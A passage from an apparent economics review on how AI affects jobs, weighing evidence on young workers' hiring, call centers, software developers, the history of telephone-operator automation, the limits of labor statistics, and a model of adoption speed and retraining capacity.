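Demirer and colleagues examine the same trade-off and find that better AI can make jobs either broader or narrower. A chain removes the need for some skills, which makes it cheaper to combine the remaining tasks in one job. AI can also make it cheaper to pass work between people, which favors narrower jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI has begun to read a radiologist's images. The hospital could combine consulting with physicians and supervising the AI in one job, or hire a specialist for each. AI automates the same task either way, but a radiologist who is good with colleagues and knows little about software would do much better if the hospital split the work.

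New kinds of work do more for total employment than for the people in a shrinking occupation. US statistical agencies didn't recognize web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018, according to Autor and Thompson. They argue that the amount of expertise for people to master isn't fixed, but that new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old work and may not arrive fast enough.

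Bottlenecks also weaken over time. Benzell and Fradkin think O-ring logic describes individual workers well, and put its importance at about 80% for them but only 20–30% for the whole economy. These are rough personal judgments, but the reasoning is sound. Given a few years, producers find other ways to make the same thing, each with a different bottleneck. The bottleneck that protects a job today may disappear because someone redesigns the product, even if AI never learns to do the task.

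Sudden changes seem most likely within individual firms and teams. An entire occupation would probably change over several years, with two main exceptions. One is work that firms everywhere organize in the same way and could hand to the same AI product. The other is an industry where AI-only companies can undercut human ones, although nobody has yet shown that AI coordinates well enough for this.

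### What success rates leave out

Suppose AI succeeds on 75% of the tasks in each of two occupations. In one, the failures are scattered through the day, each task needs its own check, and customers would buy much more at a lower price. In the other, AI's successes come one after another, one person can check the result, and demand is fixed. The first occupation might grow while the second loses most of its jobs, and measuring success rates more accurately would not reveal the difference.

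To tell them apart, a forecaster has to study how people in the occupation work. The order of the tasks and where someone checks them show where a chain could form. The time each task takes, and whether workers would use extra time to do the rest better, show how much could be gained by automating only part of the job. The forecaster also needs to know which tasks keep unqualified people out, how strongly customers respond to price, and whether a new company could sell the same service with almost no staff.

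Much of this information isn't in O*NET. Gans recommends recording how workers divide their time before and after their employer adopts AI, measuring the quality of the tasks they keep, and watching job advertisements for new specialist roles. Until such records exist, forecasters can use the MIT trend to estimate when AI will become good enough at an occupation's written tasks, but not to predict whether employers will respond by cutting jobs, redesigning them or hiring more people.

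## What employment data have shown so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so employers have had four years to respond to language models. Through mid-2026, US data show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but employers have hired fewer young people into them. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

### What each outcome would look like

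| What AI has done so far | Hiring in exposed occupations | Layoffs | Pay and hours | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced workers gradually and broadly | Slows in most of them, at all ages | Hardly change | Grow a little more slowly | Rises slightly faster for exposed workers |
| Replaced workers abruptly | Stops in a few of them | Jump | Hours drop | Jumps in those few |
| Raised demand for workers | Speeds up | Fall | Rise | Falls |
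| Had no effect yet | Same as elsewhere | Same as elsewhere | Same as elsewhere | Same as elsewhere |

Hiring should usually fall before layoffs rise, because a firm can shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts yearly staff turnover in US contact centers at 30–45%. At 30%, a center with 100 agents loses 30 a year. To shrink by 5%, it can hire 25 replacements instead of 30, which cuts hiring by 17% without any layoffs (own calculation).

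### Total employment and unemployment

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of US workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in the occupations most exposed to it should be falling. In an article for Brookings, the lab's researchers reported that the labor market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 the lab still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

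Unemployment has followed the same pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found in official survey data running into 2026 that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never finds a first job has no occupation in these data, so a collapse in entry-level hiring could leave the rate for exposed occupations unchanged.

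Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that employment in white-collar industries had fallen 1.9% since November 2022, while other private employment had grown 4.1%. White-collar industries added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. The figures cover whole industries, such as banking and media, and some of the loss may be due to overhiring during the pandemic.

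*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

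### Young workers

The difference is much larger among people starting their careers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so it is 19% lower in the exposed groups than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Over the same period, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

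This is compatible with stable national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 2% (own calculation).

The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, and their base pay has changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and stock. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

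If AI is responsible, the losses should be largest where people use it to replace work. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, but did not change significantly with collaborative use. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Neither result proves that AI caused the decline, but both are harder to explain by a general slump.

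In *You're (not) Hired*, Census Bureau economist Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern in government records that match workers to employers. Tucker compared combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. Tucker reports that in the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

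### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in another respect but differ in exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group had fallen behind the least exposed group by June 2026, at firms present in the data since 2018.

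| Other difference taken into account | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work, from job postings | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Tucker, by contrast, estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not the rapid fall in hiring.

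The pandemic explains part of the longer history. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came afterward, so earlier overhiring is unlikely to explain them. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes the result very little.

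Education is a more serious challenge, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points (own calculation). But exposed occupations are mostly graduate occupations, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect along with other changes affecting graduates. Some of the decline could come from disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

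Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as possible and still found a link in the payroll data. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring and remote work are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

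A general shortage of openings hurts young people most, since they need someone to hire them. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the weakness among recent graduates to a low hiring rate and finds no large AI-related losses in high-tech industries. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens compare several explanations for the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds and attribute about a third of it to growing demand for AI skills, Higher Ed Dive reports. This measures what employers want from applicants, not whether AI is doing the work they would have been hired to do.

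The size of the gap also depends on the dataset. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two datasets give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of that difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few small employers. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole US economy, though the decline in office-based industries looks real.

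### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores can't show whether the firms that cut hiring were using AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared the earnings and hours of adopters and non-adopters after chatbots arrived. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

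Most employers in these occupations had already taken some initiative on chatbots, so the small effects don't mean the tools went unused. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it did not fall more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

This is good evidence against large early effects at the firms that adopted AI. It would not detect a change that affected all firms equally, such as employers everywhere hiring fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve. It could also miss job losses if growing firms adopt AI first.

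Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided the last problem. They studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing software projects. Each firm's contract had a review date fixed before GitHub launched Copilot for Enterprise, its AI coding assistant, in January 2023. The review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with earlier review dates tended to adopt it earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

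A review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points within a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8% on average (own calculation from the published coefficient). If the whole effect came from firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, their hiring fell by 36%, though the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 3% to 65%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, and departures did not change detectably.

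A simple comparison of adopters with other firms in the same data shows the opposite, a 1.8% rise in software engineering jobs, because adopters were already growing before adoption. The Danish estimates could miss job losses for the same reason, although they cover a much wider range of work.

A 36% fall in hiring reduces the number of jobs by much less than 36%. If a firm that normally replaces 12% of its technical staff each year cut that hiring by 36%, it would have about 4% fewer technical staff after a year. By June 2025, when the data end, 62% of the firms had bought Copilot.

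### Call centers

Customer support looks like an obvious candidate for early job losses, since most of the work is conversation and companies already sell AI systems that do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said such jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

Call center employment has started to fall, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives has fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 (own calculation from figures in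 Contact Center Pipeline).

Outsourcing has continued to grow in the Philippines, a center of the industry. The country's industry association reports that the sector added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. The two sets of figures are compatible because the Philippine total covers one country and an earlier period, and includes outsourced business services besides call centers.

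Work may also be moving there from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI makes labor easier to trade across borders because it makes language easier to trade. So an American agent could lose a job because AI makes a Filipino agent a better substitute. But offshoring alone doesn't explain a fall in the world total unless the jobs are moving to places that Revelio's data cover poorly.

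The Philippine industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The Straits Times reports that the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and the new one requires about 4%, close to the 2025 rate, so the cut may just correct an unrealistic plan. US proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring there, regardless of AI.

A forecaster who knew only the MIT success rates would have got the general direction right but much else wrong. The rates for office and sales tasks lie between those for legal and repair work, so they give no reason to single out customer support. For a six-minute text task, the equation for frontier models gives 65% success at the end of 2023 and 85% in October 2026 (own calculation). A forecaster who counted each success as work that no longer needed a person would have predicted a collapse in employment.

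Evidence on productivity would have led to a better forecast. In a study that The Straits Times cites, support workers resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI assistance. If the number of issues stayed the same, a center would need 13% fewer agents (own calculation), which is still a larger drop than the one seen so far.

In middle-income countries, call center employment rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has grown. The forecaster would also have expected other office employment to weaken about as much. Perhaps support work is easier to hand over to AI because firms already measure it closely and route it through software.

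Job growth elsewhere doesn't necessarily help the people who leave. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of those who change occupation move into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Software development

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US workers but accounted for over a third of the queries to Claude in early 2025. Yet *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), an analysis of official survey data published in March, found that the number of programmers was still rising.

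The two Federal Reserve economists estimate that coder employment has grown about 3% a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. To account for slumps in the industries that employ coders, they calculate how many coders there would be if coders' share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. Actual coder employment slowed more than this calculated number did. If the slowdown lasted three years, there would now be roughly 9% fewer coders than on the earlier trend (own calculation).

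The method should remove the effect of interest rates or pandemic overhiring on an industry as a whole. But if companies short of money cut new software projects first, coders would lose more jobs than their colleagues, and the method would not remove that difference.

Demand is one likely reason software employment has kept growing while call center employment has shrunk. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper and better software has historically led customers to buy so much more of it that developer employment rose. People probably don't want many more customer service calls just because each call costs less. Total software employment can also grow despite the sharp fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon found, if firms keep experienced engineers and hire fewer beginners.

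The MIT study may also be a poor guide to software development because its tasks come from O*NET. Crane and Soto found that O*NET's tasks for software developers are mostly things like designing software and meeting clients, which makes it look as if developers hardly code. The study's tasks will therefore underrepresent coding, the work that AI has changed most.

### Steady totals and sudden changes

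The gap for young workers in the ADP data reached 15% by July 2025 and 19% by June 2026. It widened steadily, by about 0.5 percentage points a month at first and 0.4 a month over the last 11 months, and did not speed up (own calculation). A rising tide in AI ability could produce this pattern, but so could thousands of firms that each cut junior hiring abruptly at different times. Copilot spread through the firms Raymond and Dillon studied over two and a half years, which is long enough for sudden changes at individual firms to look gradual in the total.

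Researchers could separate the two by following individual firms before and after they adopt AI. They can't yet do this with the ADP data because the firms are anonymous and so can't be matched to records of AI adoption.

In Tucker's data, hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by what AI could do at the time. Few firms could have reorganized around it by then, and the MIT equation gives a success rate of only 44% on the median task for that date (own calculation). Some employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI's effects. Otherwise, something else must have depressed hiring in the same industries at about the same time.

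The data rule out a sudden fall in employment for experienced workers, but not a slow decline. In the ADP payroll data, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew about half a percentage point a year less than the average (own calculation). This gap could be the start of broad displacement, a result of weak junior hiring, or an ordinary difference between occupations. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the Danish data in December 2024, so neither covers the effects of the most recent models.

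## Whether gradual progress gives workers and governments warning

It is not yet clear from employment data whether AI has begun to displace workers broadly, so anyone who wants advance warning needs earlier signs. Mertens and colleagues think that measured progress in AI can provide them. They argue that AI's success rates rise gradually and therefore fairly predictably, which gives workers, firms and governments "a limited but potentially valuable window of several years" in which to adapt. They also call the rising tide a double-edged sword, since such broad progress leaves fewer kinds of text-based work beyond AI's abilities.

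Other accounts of the study are less cautious. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, MIT's summary of the April version, Krass drops the word "limited" and calls the pattern good news because it gives everyone time to adapt. Lorica's introduction to the October conversation with Thompson goes from AI's abilities to its effects, suggesting that the impact on most occupations may be gradual.

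Getting from a smooth curve to a useful warning takes five premises:

1. AI's average ability will keep to its recent trend.
2. The average shows when AI will affect a particular occupation.
3. Firms respond about as gradually as AI improves.
4. Employment data reveal the change soon enough.
5. The people who get the warning can act on it, and will.

Mertens and colleagues don't set out their argument this way, and they caution that AI being able to do a task is not the same as it being used for that task. But gradual progress won't give workers and governments the warning they need if any of these premises is badly wrong.

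### From the trend to a particular job

AI progress can be gradual for years and then speed up, as the AI forecasters who revised their views in November 2026 expect it to. If the yearly gain doubled at the start of 2027, people would have one year's notice instead of two before AI reached 90% success on the median task.

The length of the window depends on the pace of progress, not on how flat the curve is. Mertens and colleagues infer a window partly because their projections are less extreme than the *AI 2027* scenario, and they acknowledge that a fast-rising tide can still do a lot of damage. If AI improved four times as fast, the success-duration curve could be just as flat, but a task would go from 20% to 80% success in about 20 months instead of 6.7 years (own calculation).

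The average is harder to apply to a particular occupation. In the July data, success falls significantly as tasks get longer in 11 of the 22 job families, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. The other 11 show no clear relationship. The researchers conclude that the relationship doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another.

A paralegal can't tell from the Legal family's average success rate when AI will disrupt their job. The family also includes lawyers and judges, and employers across these occupations face different costs of checking, volumes of work and legal risks. Sampling error is a smaller obstacle, because the 600 graded answers for Legal are enough to estimate the average to within about four percentage points, or roughly five months of progress at the trend rate (own calculation, treating the answers as independent).

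### Telephone exchanges

The best historical evidence on whether firms respond gradually comes from telephone operating, a job that has almost vanished. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, used mechanical switches and dial telephones to replace the operators who connected local calls. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators.

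Dial service spread slowly nationwide. It covered 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and didn't reach the last of them until 1978. During the 1930s, its share grew by less than three percentage points a year on average (own calculation).

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switch in each city from company records and over 26,000 newspaper pages, then matched the dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the telephone company usually converted everyone at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. They compared women aged 16 to 25 before and after the switch, with cities that hadn't switched as a control for other changes. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50–80%.

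Each exchange needed two to three years of preparation, because the company had to get regulatory approval, hand out dial telephones and draw up new directories. The switch then took a few minutes. An operator could therefore have had good warning from her employer's plans, but very little from the national trend. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Larger cities tended to go first, but a city's population, income, union history, workforce and state together explain only about 35% of the variation in switch dates.

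Employment figures would have misled anyone looking for a warning. The number of young telephone operators had been growing before the typical city switched to automated exchanges, and the rising cost of handling so many calls by hand was one of AT&T's reasons for the change.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread somewhat differently. A city usually had only one telephone company, and it couldn't convert half a switchboard as easily as an insurer can use AI to write half its letters. Feigenbaum and Gross say that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today are likely to. But an employer that adopts a language model doesn't have to distribute new telephones, so the preparations that might warn its workers may be much shorter. Firms can also change a job abruptly by automating several of its tasks at once. The telephone study shows only that a smooth national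 curve can consist of sudden local changes, but that possibility makes the third premise unsafe.

### Recessions

Firms may also wait until business is bad to make changes that technology already allows. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that recessions accounted for most of the US job losses in routine occupations, the middle-skill jobs that follow set procedures and that computers and machines have been taking over for decades. They proposed that this is why US employment now recovers so slowly after recessions, since people whose jobs have gone for good need time to move into other work. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) cite figures showing that employment grew by just over 5% in the two years after a typical recession before 1990, but by just under 1% after recessions since then.

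If AI follows the same pattern, success rates could rise for years with little effect on employment, and then a recession could bring several years' worth of job cuts at once. Forecasters can't tell from the MIT trend when that recession will come.

Two other US studies lend this some support. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change?*, used job advertisements to examine whether firms adjust to technology gradually or in bursts. Graetz and Michaels report that employers raised their skill requirements more where the 2007–2009 recession was more severe, and that the increase lasted. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2020), in *The cyclical component of labor market polarization and jobless recoveries*, sorted occupations into two groups that roughly match routine and non-routine work. They found that employment in both groups began to behave differently over the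 business cycle around 1990, which weakened later recoveries. This finding offers only partial support because the change wasn't confined to routine jobs.

The main challenge comes from Graetz and Michaels, who looked at 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011 across 28 industries in 17 developed countries. They reasoned that if technology causes jobless recoveries in the United States, it should also cause them in other rich countries, which have lost middle-skill jobs to machines too. It apparently doesn't, since employment outside the United States did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985 than before, even though output did. Industries with more routine work, or more work that robots could do, fared no worse than others in recent recoveries, and neither did middle-skill employment.

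Graetz and Michaels use annual data, which is crude for dating recessions, but their data do show the American pattern for the United States, so the method can detect it where it exists. A better objection is that they compare industries, whereas Jaimovich and Siu look at occupations. After 1985, routine-intensive industries outside the United States did not grow more slowly than others over the long run either, so there may have been few industry-level losses that could be concentrated in recessions.

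Graetz and Michaels suggest that American institutions could be responsible, and cite research on extended unemployment benefits and weaker unions. If they are right, a recession would threaten gradual adjustment more in the United States than in Europe. The type of technology may also matter. AT&T installed fewer dial exchanges during the Great Depression, probably because they required a large upfront investment. Adopting AI usually costs much less, so a recession seems more likely to speed up adoption than to delay it.

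### What labor statistics can detect

The fourth premise requires employment data that are both quick and detailed, and official US statistics are rarely both. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 60,000 households each month and publishes the results within weeks. A separate survey of employers covers roughly 800 occupations, according to OhioLMI, Ohio's labor statistics service. It is far larger, but each estimate combines three years of responses and comes out about a year late, so a decline that began today would take several years to show up in full.

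The monthly survey is faster but includes few people in any one occupation. It samples about one US household in 2,200, so it would include about 200 workers from a hypothetical occupation of 440,000. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size up or down by about 14 (the square root of 200), or 7%. Averaging a year of surveys reduces the error only to about 4%, because the survey covers the same households several times. The difference between two yearly averages has an error of about 5.5%, so employment has to fall by nearly 11% before the drop lies outside the usual 95% margin (own calculations).

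If this occupation loses 3% of its jobs every year, it is down 11.5% after four years, but the chance that the survey shows a statistically significant fall is still only slightly above 50%. The table shows how many years it takes for that chance to pass 80% (own calculations).

| Workers in the occupation | Loses 3% a year | Loses 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 220,000 | 8 years | 3 years |
| 440,000 | 6 years | 2 years |
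| 4.4 million | 2 years | 1 year |

These figures are optimistic because they assume every household answers. BLS publishes formulas for calculating the margins more exactly. Checking every occupation for a fall also produces false alarms. If nothing had changed in any of 800 occupations, about 20 would still show a statistically significant fall by chance (own calculation).

A fall in hiring is harder to see than layoffs. People who lose their jobs often claim unemployment benefits, which the government counts every week. The household survey also classifies them by their last occupation, according to BLS's *Technical Documentation*. People who never get hired are missing from both the claims count and the survey's figures by last occupation.

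Total employment also responds slowly. If a firm that loses 12% of its staff each year suddenly cuts hiring by 36%, its workforce takes more than five years to fall halfway to its new level (own calculation). An abrupt cut in hiring can therefore look like a gradual decline in the number of jobs.

Payroll records covering millions of workers solve much of the sampling problem, and researchers used them to find the decline in young workers' employment. But private companies hold these records, which often leave out small employers.

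### When most text-based work changes together

AI's effects are harder to identify, even with perfect data, because AI progress is broad. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had switched to dial telephone service with cities that hadn't, because 91% of the cities in their sample still lacked it in 1940 (own calculation). Language models became available everywhere at about the same time, so researchers mostly compare occupations with high and low exposure to them.

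That comparison measures only the difference between the two groups. If AI lowered hiring by 10% in highly exposed occupations and by 6% in less exposed ones, the comparison would show an effect of four percentage points. If the losses grew to 15% and 13% a few years later, the measured effect would shrink to two points, although both groups would be worse off. Occupations that consist mostly of physical work can still serve as a comparison group, but they respond differently to interest rates, construction booms and other factors.

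Mertens and colleagues warn that workers may not be able to protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does less well. In the MIT data, AI's success rate is at least 49.8% in every job family, so there is no large group of written tasks that it consistently fails at. The widest gap between job families amounts to only about two years of progress.

Young women had better options when telephone exchanges were automated in the 1920s and 1930s. Automation eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in a city, but growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the loss. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Today AI can also do much of a secretary's writing. Restaurant work is safer because much of it is physical, but it typically pays less. Workers can still move into jobs that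 depend on physical or personal contact, though many would have to give up skills they spent years learning.

### Who can use a warning

The telephone study also followed individual operators. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those whose city had switched were about 11 points less likely to be in the same line of work, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less.

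Women who reached working age after the switch did much better, and their overall employment rate did not fall. They could choose another occupation before investing in one. However, Feigenbaum and Gross found signs that job losses outweighed new openings in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

Warning therefore helps most when people have little to lose by changing course. A student can pick a different degree, but a 50-year-old claims handler has to weigh the certain cost of retraining against a job loss that may never happen. Her occupation might even grow if lower prices bring in enough new business. She can reasonably decide to wait, but when progress is gradual, there is no obvious point at which she should stop waiting.

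Employers usually know more than their workers, since they decide when to reorganize, but they may not want to tell their staff years ahead. Some telephone companies did ask local businesses to help find work for the operators they no longer needed. A US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators found that after a year, the telephone company had re-employed 18 and another 33 had found work in other industries. That leaves 27, about a third, in neither group (own calculation). Many of the women were out of work for a time and then earned less.

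### The case for Mertens and colleagues

Despite these problems, slow and broad progress gives more notice than a sudden jump in a narrow field. If AI mastered the written tasks of one small profession as quickly as it did the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, workers in that profession would have at most about a year's notice, and the change would barely show up in a survey of all occupations.

Progress in AI is also much easier to measure than its effect on jobs. Suppose AI succeeds on 80% of median tasks today. In a year, the rate would be about 86% on the MIT trend, or 90% if the yearly gain doubled. Around 500 graded answers would give an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates (own calculation, treating the answers as independent and the trend as known). A realistic test would need more, because each grader marks several answers and so the grades aren't fully independent, but the MIT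 team has already collected over 60,000. The household survey would need six years of data for the same chance of detecting a 3% yearly decline in the invented occupation above.

Mertens and colleagues recommend that governments plan for widespread improvement in AI instead of the automation of a few narrow activities. Some preparations, such as better labor statistics or support for workers regardless of which job they lose, would be useful even if nobody could predict which occupation would be disrupted next, or when. The trend gives adequate warning for these measures. It is much less useful to a worker deciding whether to leave a particular job, or to an agency that wants to retrain people before their employers cut staff.

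### Where the earliest notice would come from

Forecasters could get closer to the second kind of warning by tracking several measures of the steps between AI ability and employment. The earliest would be repeated task tests, which give each new model the same scenarios several times and can be run as soon as the model is available. Results for separate groups of tasks could reveal a sudden jump that the overall average hides. These tests would not measure the cost of checking AI output or the difficulty of fitting AI into a firm. They could also become misleading if developers trained models on the published scenarios, so researchers would have to keep some scenarios secret.

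The next measurement is the cost per accepted output, which is everything a firm spends on setting up AI, running it, and checking and correcting its work, divided by the number of outputs the firm uses. When this falls below the cost of having a worker do the task, the firm has reached the adoption point. The cost per accepted output would fall if checking became cheaper or installation easier, even in a year when success rates barely moved. It leaves out the damage from errors missed in checking, unless someone traces them later. It can also miss savings from giving AI several steps at once, if firms record costs for each step separately. Small firms would need their own figures, because they spread set-up costs over fewer tasks.

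Use without human checking is a later sign, but it is closer to job losses. As long as people review every output, their time limits how far a firm can reduce its staff. A rise in the share of AI work that reaches customers unreviewed would suggest that this limit is disappearing. The share could also rise because managers have become careless, so it should be compared with error rates. It would also miss job losses in occupations where the law requires a person to approve every output, even if one person now approves the work of ten. Surveys that cover only whether people use AI don't measure this share, so firms would have to report it from their own records.

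Hiring is the last of these indicators and the only one that measures employment directly. Monthly counts of new hires, by occupation and age, would usually fall before total employment did. They would not show whether AI was the cause, because high interest rates or a weak economy also reduce hiring, and some employers may hire less in anticipation of AI they haven't yet adopted. Hiring can also stay strong until just before a firm reorganizes, as the growth in telephone operators before the switch to dial suggests.

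## When policy should act

How early governments need to act on AI and jobs depends on how fast workers are displaced as well as how many. If AI comes to do a third of today's work over several decades, many of the people affected will retire or change jobs anyway. If the same change takes five years, most of them will need new work at about the same time.

### Why speed matters

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, isolates the effect of speed by holding fixed the amount of work that AI eventually takes over. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining uses run out. If a is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already adopted, it grows by κ · a · (1 − a) a year, where κ sets the speed. Displacement is fastest when adoption is halfway:

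peak displacement = ῑκ / 4

Here ῑ is the share of all work that AI eventually takes over, and the result is a share of the workforce per year. Levy Yeyati sets ῑ at 35% and compares two adoption speeds. On the slow path, κ is 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, and displacement peaks at 2.625% of the workforce a year. On the fast path, κ is 1, adoption takes 4.4 years to cover the same range, and displacement peaks at 8.75% a year (own calculation). In both cases, 31.5% of the workforce eventually lose their work (own calculation).

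Displaced workers in the model need training, advice or a new credential before they can move into other work, and the system that provides these can handle only so many people. The number who complete the process each year is

Z · (1 − e^(−1.26 · U/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. With almost nobody waiting, a person takes about nine and a half months on average. If the queue holds as many people as the system can handle in a year, the average rises to about 17 months, and with three times as many it is about three years (own calculations).

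Some people give up during a long wait for training and leave the labor force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. Those who complete their training enter other sectors in larger numbers at once, which lowers wages there and makes waiting even less attractive. With a training capacity of 2.625% of the workforce a year, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force for good on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. These workers make up 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce, respectively (own calculation).

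Fast adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it would make up for the lost earnings if AI eventually raised labor productivity by at least 12.0%. That threshold falls to 7.2% if the free time of people who leave the labor force is worth 58% of the earnings they give up, a figure from an experiment with job applicants. In two scenarios based on OECD estimates, the productivity gain is about 4.1% and 9.4%. Fast adoption would therefore make up for the losses only in the optimistic scenario, and only if free time is counted at that value.

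The 8% figure comes from a US survey of displaced workers, and Levy Yeyati fitted the model to it. The 26% is a result of the model and depends on two assumed quantities, the eventual amount of automation and retraining capacity. If AI takes over 25% of work instead of 35%, the lenient break-even gain drops from 7.2% to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%. Nobody has measured retraining capacity. The reference value would mean a capacity of about 4.5 million people a year in a workforce of 170 million (own calculation). The main federal training program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, although most people return to work without it.

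Training capacity matters about as much as speed. Halving it raises the share who leave for good on the slow path from 8% to 24.4%, almost as much as switching to the fast path does. Doubling it cuts the lenient break-even gain to 3.4%, so fast adoption would pass the lenient test even in the pessimistic OECD scenario. A government that can't control how quickly firms adopt AI could still prevent much of the harm by expanding training beforehand.

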